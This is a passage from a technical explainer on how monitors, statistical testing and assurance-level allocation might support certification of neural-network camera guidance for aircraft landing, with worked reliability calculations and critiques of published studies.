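Here p(xᵢ) is the probability of condition xᵢ in service, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the tester selects it, and f(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sun is close to the runway in the image on 1 approach in 1,000, but the tester puts it there in 500 of 1,000 runs. Each failure in those 500 runs gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. If there are 50 such failures and no others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 10⁻⁴. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 runs to find one failure.

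*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing test runs automatically. Durand and colleagues use this method as the statistical verifier in their certification argument. After each round, it fits a model that predicts where the system will fail. It then tests one point where the model is uncertain, one on the predicted edge of a failure region and one where failure seems likely. Finally, it calculates the failure probability from the model's predictions on a grid of 250,000 points.

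On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1% of the true probability after 999 runs. The researchers then tested a neural network that finds runways in X-Plane images, varying only the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. The verifier found 571 failures in 999 runs and estimated the failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³. At that probability, ordinary sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of runs.

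The figure of 5.8 × 10⁻³ should not go into a safety case. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that it depends heavily on how often they assume each condition occurs. They use a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees for the glide slope angle and report 333 rounds of testing. Durand and colleagues give the same figure with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees and 33 rounds. The change in standard deviation alone reduces the share of approaches steeper than 4 degrees from 2.3% to 0.04%, so it is unlikely that both papers correctly describe the same calculation.

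The units don't match either. The verifier estimates how often the network misses a runway at a randomly chosen point, but Durand and colleagues compare the result with a target of 10⁻⁴ per approach. If the network always fails 3.5 nautical miles from the runway, every approach that starts farther out will include a failure. They suggest, among other remedies, switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles.

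The verifier needs only a yes or no from each run, so it could also test a monitor. A developer would count a run as a failure if the monitor accepted a dangerously wrong position. Neither paper does this. Durand and colleagues include a "health monitor" that checks the runway's geometry and looks for jumps in position, but their failure estimate covers only the runway detector.

Two parameters are also far too few to describe a landing. With eight, an equally fine grid would have about 4 × 10²¹ points, so the final step would need a different method. No sampling method can find a failure caused by something the simulator leaves out. Durand and colleagues propose flying some of the verifier's test points to check the simulator against reality.

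### Injecting faults

A developer can also add faults to recordings of good approaches. Blurring an image tests the whole chain, including how the network reacts. Moving a corner by 10 pixels after the network has marked it tests the residual check with a fault of known size. Giving the solver the coordinates of a parallel runway tests whether other sensors catch the error.

Injected faults are easy to produce, but a large number of them can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The test by Dario and colleagues used more than 33,000 damaged images, covering only 79 runways and five kinds of damage. Many of these images may not cause a dangerous position, and an image that causes no fault can't show whether the monitor misses faults.

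The larger problem is that injection tests only the kinds of fault someone thought to inject. If the monitor always missed even 1% of faults, as with haze in the earlier budget example, that 1% would outweigh a perfect result on 30,000 injected faults. To show that kinds missing from the injection list make up less than 1.25% of faults, a developer would need about 240 naturally occurring faults, all of kinds already on the list. Injection therefore works best for finding weaknesses and for measuring how the miss rate changes with the size of a known fault.

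### Silent trials and recordings in service

A developer can collect natural faults in a silent trial, in which the camera and its monitor run during ordinary flights but control nothing. The aircraft follows an ILS or corrected satellite guidance, and the developer later compares the camera's position estimate with that reference. The table assumes that a dangerous fault occurs on 1 in 1,000 approaches and that the monitor misses none of them.

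| | Cargo airline in the earlier example | Larger fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches per year | About 21,000 | 1 million |
| Dangerous faults per year | About 21 | 1,000 |
| Time to support a miss rate of 1 in 80 | 11 to 12 years | 3 months |
| Time to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 | About 1,400 years | 30 years |

A large fleet could therefore check the looser figure quickly, in real weather and with real camera faults. Even a small fleet would reveal faults that nobody had thought to inject, and the developer could reproduce these in simulation.

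A silent trial still has limits. The reference must be much more accurate than the alert limit, or the developer cannot tell whether the camera or the reference was wrong. Trials that use an ILS cover only runways that have one, but the camera may be meant for runways that don't. An aircraft on good guidance also stays close to the centreline. If the camera were steering, its errors could move the aircraft to positions that never appeared in the trial.

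Recordings made in service can add more evidence, but a system that stores only rejected images will never record a missed detection. The operator also has to keep a random sample of accepted approaches and compare the camera's position estimates with an independent measurement. Where the camera is the only guidance, that measurement might have to come from a satellite receiver whose data the developer corrects after the flight. A retrained network needs its monitor tested again, so approaches flown with the old version cannot automatically count towards the 30 million for the new one.

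## How is a monitor argued to be sufficient?

A developer argues that a monitor is sufficient through a series of linked claims that starts with a list of dangerous failures and ends with a safe action after each alert. The argument is strongest when a simple rule can recognise the danger from measurements other than the image. Engineers can then develop the monitor by ordinary methods to a high assurance level, which may allow a lower level for the network. A monitor that has to judge the image itself can be as hard to assure as the network, so the argument is weakest there.

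### The chain of claims

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Usual objection |
|---|---|---|
| The list of dangerous failures is complete | Hazard assessment, fault trees, faults seen in flight trials | A network can fail in ways that nobody has imagined |
| The monitor detects each failure often enough and soon enough | Miss rates for each kind of fault, timing tests on the aircraft's computer | Faults in service may be harder to detect than those in the tests |
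| The monitor does not fail together with the network | Separate sensors, data and developers, and tests on the network's own faults | Low sun or a database error can defeat both |
| The system notices when the monitor fails | Self-tests with inputs that should trigger an alert | A self-test finds a dead processor but not a badly chosen threshold |
| A safe action remains after the alert | Trials of go-arounds and of switching to another landing aid | The aircraft may be too low, or have no other aid |
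| False alarms stay within budget | Recordings of complete approaches | A stricter monitor catches more faults but also raises more false alarms |

In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén work through the first steps for an imaginary landing aid called Smart Eye. Its neural networks detect runway lights, surfaces and markings in infrared and low-light images, to help a pilot decide whether to keep descending in poor visibility. Their hazard assessment lists four failures.

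| Failure | Class | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Eye finds no runway features by the decision height | Minor | 10⁻³ |
| It loses them below the decision height | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| It loses them below 100 feet | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| It matches features to the wrong entries in the runway database | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |

The pilot responds to each of the first three failures by going around, but this is more dangerous nearer the ground. The fourth failure gives the pilot no warning. To prevent the fourth failure, Smart Eye compares the features its networks find with a database of the lights and markings at each runway.

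In the fault tree, the pilot sees wrong information only if a network misidentifies a feature and the database entry is also corrupt or out of date. Forsberg and colleagues call this extremely unlikely but give no probabilities. Their tree also omits a case in which the aircraft's own position is wrong. Smart Eye uses that position to work out where each light is on the ground, so if it is off by the distance between two parallel runways, lights on the wrong runway can match correct database entries. The comparison with the database is useful, but the argument for it fails at the first claim because the list of failures is incomplete.

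The fourth claim, that the system detects a failed monitor, is easier to quantify. Suppose the monitor's hardware fails silently about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the network produces a dangerous fault in 1 of 1,000 approaches. If the system tests the monitor before every two-hour flight, the chance that it has failed by the approach is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the integrity risk per approach. If mechanics test it only every 500 hours, the average chance is 2.5 × 10⁻³ and the added risk is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 25 times a budget of 10⁻⁷. A self-test could feed the monitor runway corner positions that no view of the runway could produce and check that it raises an alert.

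### A simple monitor around a complex function

In *run-time assurance*, a simple, conventionally developed monitor guards a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify. The standards organisation ASTM International describes this design in its standard F3269, whose 2017 edition was written for uncrewed aircraft. It has four parts:

- The complex function does the work. In a landing system, this is the camera, network and pose solver.
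- The safety monitor watches for unsafe behaviour, for example by comparing the camera's position with an inertial one.
- The switch disconnects the complex function when the monitor raises an alert.
- The recovery function brings the aircraft to a safe state, for instance by flying a go-around.

The last three parts have to be "pedigreed", meaning that their developers followed recognised assurance methods, but the complex function does not have to be. The standard's appendix gives an example in which the complex function is a human pilot and the system takes over to avoid flying into the ground.

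Cima and colleagues describe a version for a taxiing aircraft, in which a network finds the runway centreline. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial data show it too far off course, or if a conventional vision algorithm disagrees with the network. A second network looks for unfamiliar images, but the designers did not trust it and gave it no role in enforcing safety, so the safety argument relies only on the parts that ordinary methods could assure.

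EASA did not accept the 2017 edition as a means of compliance. Cima and colleagues, who include EASA staff, are concerned first about the recovery. A taxiing aircraft can stop, although this may be dangerous on an active runway, but a landing aircraft needs enough height to climb away. Suppose an airliner descends 22 m during a six-second time to alert, then another 15 m before it starts to climb. Any error that begins below 37 m could bring it to the ground before it climbs, possibly beside the runway. With a two-second time to alert, that height is about 22 m.

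Switching to another landing aid can also create hazards. If guidance from the camera has led the aircraft 30 m to one side, the autopilot suddenly has a 30 m error to correct at the switch, and may bank sharply close to the ground. Engineers therefore have to analyse the whole system, including the moment of switching, and not just each part separately.

In *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues consider run-time assurance an option for fail-passive functions, which can safely shut down after a fault, but rule it out for fail-active ones, which have to keep working. Landing guidance changes from fail-passive to fail-active as the aircraft descends. At 500 feet, the system can withdraw guidance and the aircraft can go around, but at 20 feet in thick fog, guidance has to continue, so the design needs a second landing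 aid that can complete the landing.

### Dividing the assurance levels

ARP4754B, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets a designer assign different assurance levels to independent parts if a dangerous failure requires mistakes in both. For a catastrophic failure condition, one part can be at level A and the other as low as C, or both can be at B. For a hazardous one, the parts can be at B and D, or both at C. A major failure condition normally requires level C, but two independent parts at level D can be enough.

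Wrong guidance in an automatic landing is catastrophic, but it reaches the autopilot only if the network is wrong and the monitor misses the error. Because both must fail, a level C network would be allowed behind a level A monitor. The switch and any sensor or database that could defeat the monitor by itself must then also meet level A.

However, each part must also meet the level required by the worst effect of its own failure. Even if the monitor works perfectly, a network failure still removes the guidance. Daedalean's engineers classified a loss of guidance with an alert as minor because they assumed that another way to land was available, and under that assumption level C is enough for the network. Forsberg and colleagues classify a loss of guidance below 100 feet as hazardous, which requires level B. Improving the monitor cannot lower that requirement, but adding a second landing aid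 could, because losing the camera would no longer mean losing all guidance.

The parts must also be independent. The residual test checks whether the runway corners fit a possible view. It is a short calculation, so it seems well suited to a level A monitor, but it relies on the network's own uncertainty estimates. Those estimates can make the protection level too small even if the level A software is correct. An assessor could reasonably refuse to treat the test and the network as independent unless the developer sets the uncertainties separately.

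Cima and colleagues go further and want a high assurance level for the network, its tracking filter and its detector for unfamiliar images as a group. They would not lower that level on account of an outside F3269 monitor, because the process for assuring the network, which includes the detector, already limits the network's errors. They leave open whether future work could justify some credit for an outside monitor.

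A lower level also doesn't change the integrity budget. However carefully engineers develop the network, they still have to show how often the monitor misses the network's errors.

### When two probabilities may be multiplied

Multiplying the network's average fault rate by the monitor's average miss rate understates the risk if the same conditions, such as the low sun in the earlier example, cause both the network's faults and the monitor's misses.

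Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this problem for systems in which one channel is very simple. They start with two channels, A and B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail. Their result is

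P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect).

If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B has a flaw, the proof assumes the worst case, in which B fails every time A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is flawed. Whether B is flawed was settled when its developers finished it, so it cannot vary with the light or weather on a particular approach. The probability that A fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that B is flawed, provided that both are known.

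The second probability expresses doubt about the design, not a failure rate. A doubt of 1 in 1,000 means that if engineers built 1,000 monitors this simple with this much care, about one would contain a flaw that could matter. Experience alone can hardly support such a figure. If 30 similar monitors had never shown a flaw, the 95% upper bound on the share with flaws would still be about 10%, so most of the support has to come from the monitor's simplicity and from mathematical proof.

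The claim that a monitor is probably perfect doesn't weaken as the fleet flies more, because a perfect monitor never fails, while one with even a small failure rate eventually will if it checks enough approaches. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* says such claims can also be used to argue that a single system will never fail during its life.

In practice, the assessor doesn't know either probability exactly, and doubts about the two may be connected. Suppose an assessor puts both at 1 in 1,000 but sees a 1% chance that both teams worked from the same mistaken description of the runways, in which case both would be 1 in 10. Each then averages about 2 in 1,000, and multiplying the averages gives 4 × 10⁻⁶. But the average of the product is 10⁻⁴, about 25 times as high. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) derives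 more pessimistic limits that hold however the assessor's doubts are connected.

### Testing the result on two kinds of monitor

A rule-based check can meet the condition if the danger is easy to define. Suppose two parallel runways are 200 m apart, the inertial position is within 50 m of the truth, and a rule rejects the camera's position if it differs from the inertial position by more than 100 m. If the network picks the wrong runway with no other error, the two positions differ by at least 150 m, so the rule rejects the camera's position. If the network picks the right runway and its error is within the 40 m alert limit, they differ by at most 90 m, so the rule accepts it. The rule catches every such wrong-runway mistake in any light or weather, as long as the few lines of software that implement it are correct.

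If the network chooses the wrong runway on 1 in 10,000 approaches and the assessor sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor's rule is imperfect, the risk of an undetected wrong choice is at most 10⁻⁷ per approach. The developer has to add the risk that the inertial position is wrong by more than 50 m. That risk depends on the sensor and on how long it has gone without a correction, so showing that the software is perfect would not cover it.

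However, a simple monitor can match its specification without being perfect in the sense that Littlewood and Rushby need, which is catching the danger every time. A check that the aircraft is inside the approach cone can run flawlessly and still accept a wrong position inside the cone. The residual test is also simple, but in the simulation by Bruvik and colleagues its design allows it to miss 1 in 80 faults because of noise. The test is therefore certain to be imperfect, which makes the second probability 1 and the bound no better than the network's own failure rate.

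A trained monitor fails the test for the same reason. The monitor that Dario and colleagues built from the runway network's internal values caught about 20% of its errors on ordinary images, so nobody could claim that it might be perfect. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the condition to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which has an extremely low failure rate instead of none, and add a small term to the bound for that rate. This could help with a simple rule whose sensors very occasionally fail, but a monitor that misses 1 fault in 100 is far from quasi-perfect. Its developer has to do all the testing needed to measure how often it misses the network's actual faults.

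Another approach is to test whether two learned perception channels fail independently, as *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) does for driverless freight trains. The method finds the pixels that mattered most to each channel's decision, then uses a chi-square test to check whether the two sets are statistically independent. If they are, the method treats missed obstacles as independent too and multiplies the channels' error rates. It leaves out shared failures that the system can detect.

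Failing to find a connection between two channels' failures is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose each channel misses 1% of obstacles and a developer tests both on 10,000 independent images. If their failures were independent, both channels would miss the obstacle in about one image. If the true rate of joint misses were three times as high, a standard test based on their count would fail to detect the difference about two times in three. Comparing pixels gives the test more data, but the developer then has to show that channels that rely on different pixels also fail on different images.

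### A runway sign reader argued to level C

The most detailed published example comes from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) describes a network that reads runway and taxiway signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. The required level depends on what the aircraft does with the result. If the system only reads the sign out to the pilot, level D is enough. It needs level C if it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A if it steers an aircraft with no pilot.

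The researchers trained and tested the network on 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 real ones, most of which they used for testing. They concluded that a developer could meet all the level D objectives of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. These objectives mainly require engineers to write requirements, review them and test the software against them. The researchers treated the training images as part of the requirements.

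From level C upwards, two kinds of objective are hard to meet with a network. The first requires engineers to write and verify *low-level requirements*, which are detailed enough to write code from. A network has trained values instead, and nobody can trace one of those values to a requirement such as "recognise a red sign". The second requires engineers to show that their tests exercise the structure of the code, which provides little information about a network. The researchers proposed several remedies, including new measures of test coverage, simulated taxi scenarios and a check for unusual internal values during operation.

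*Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, describes a system in which two networks at level D process each image and a monitor compares their outputs. The networks have different designs and programming languages, and different people developed them. One was trained on images from the simulator FlightGear, the other on images from X-Plane. The monitor marks the output as invalid if the networks classify the sign differently or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little.

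The researchers then examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at D. They report meeting 14 directly. They covered four more by testing the network on an ordinary computer instead of testing the final aircraft code. They justify the last five by their use of two networks and a monitor, but their detailed table supports this for only four. The fifth appears to be the analysis of how parts of the software exchange data, which they left to conventional methods and did not carry out.

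The researchers show that two different networks and a simple comparison can fill gaps in the paperwork for level C. They report no rate for joint errors, so they don't show how often both networks make the same mistake. They set the overlap threshold at 0.32 to limit false alarms and keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to meet a permitted miss rate. They also mistakenly report a mean overlap of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.54. Overlap lies between 0 and 1, so with that mean its standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.47.

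The same threshold would be much too loose for a runway. Two boxes of equal size can be about half a width apart and still have an overlap of 0.32. On a runway 45 m wide, that is about 23 m, more than the 16 m available for all sideways errors in the earlier automatic landing example. Two networks can both identify a sign as red while placing it in slightly different positions, but a landing system depends on the exact position. A monitor for two landing networks would also need to compare the positions they calculate, using a threshold derived from the alert limit.

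### Why a collision-avoidance network is easier to check

The argument is much closer to complete for networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Designers calculate the best advice in advance for every combination of a few numbers, such as the distance, bearing and heading of the other aircraft, and store it in a table. The table is too large for current aircraft computers, so designers train a network to reproduce it in compressed form.

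Christensen and colleagues, whose design adds a smaller table of corrections to the networks, checked two such systems at every entry.

| | Turning left or right | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries in total | About 2.2 million | About 36 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and correction table | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

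The correction table acts as a perfect monitor for these entries, so the network's quality no longer affects safety. A worse network only needs a larger table. By comparison, a conventional table for the full collision-avoidance system needs at least 4 GiB.

Even this guarantee covers only the listed combinations, and the software rounds every real situation to the nearest one. The turning system uses 41 bearings, about one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. At a range of 10,000 feet (3 km), rounding can shift the other aircraft sideways by almost 800 feet (240 m). The systems are also simplified. In the turning system, for example, both aircraft fly at the same fixed speed. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full turning system would have about 1.2 billion combinations for each network.

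A camera image has far more possible versions. Even a 10-by-10-pixel image in which each pixel is either black or white has about 10³⁰, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A faster computer would not solve the problem, because nobody has a table of right answers for images. The image may not even contain the right answer, since a single camera needs the runway's width from a database to work out the distance.

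A developer can still exhaustively check the logic later in the chain that decides whether to alert. This logic takes only a few numbers as input, such as the protection level, the height and the difference between two position estimates. Engineers can divide the range of each into steps and check every combination. This would support a claim that the monitor always acts correctly on the numbers it receives, but not a claim that those numbers describe the real situation.

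### How much of the safety claim can the monitor carry?

Schweiger and colleagues argue that run-time assurance already complies fully with current certification rules, provided that engineers can build the monitor and the backup by certifiable methods and keep both strictly separate from the network. They see no reason why any kind of AI, even one that keeps learning in flight, could not operate inside such a "safety container". On this view, the safety claim depends mostly on the monitor, and the authority needs to know much less about the network.

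Cima and colleagues doubt that such a monitor is possible for a sufficiently complex task. They argue that if a monitor has to be complex to detect the faults, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the main function. For instance, a second network that could reliably tell whether the first had found the runway could probably be used to find the runway itself. They add that even a perfect monitor only reveals failures and doesn't make them rarer. Schweiger and colleagues agree about learned monitors, which they think complicate certification by moving the problem to another component.

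For a runway camera, each side is right about different failures.

| Dangerous failure | What the monitor needs to know | Can a simple rule decide? |
|---|---|---|
| The system is used at night, outside its ODD | Time and place | Yes |
| The network follows the wrong parallel runway | A rough position from another source | Yes |
| The network misplaces one corner | The other corners and their true uncertainty | Partly, because noise can hide the fault |
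| All the corners shift together by 20 m | A position accurate to a few metres from another source | Only while that source is available |
| Patchy fog hides the far end of the runway | What the image shows | No, unless another sensor reveals the resulting error |

The monitor can support most of the claim for the first two failures. For the others, it depends on accurate sensors or on a judgement about the image. In the earlier example of satellite jamming, the inertial position could support a 40 m alert limit for only about 40 seconds. After that, the system could still detect a wrong runway but could not rule out an error slightly above the limit.

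Suppose such smaller errors occur on 1 in 10,000 approaches and the monitor catches half of them. The risk is then 5 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, or 500 times a target of 10⁻⁷, however well the monitor handles everything else. To meet the target with the same monitor, the developer would have to show that the network makes these errors on no more than 1 in 5 million approaches, so the safety claim would again depend mostly on the network.
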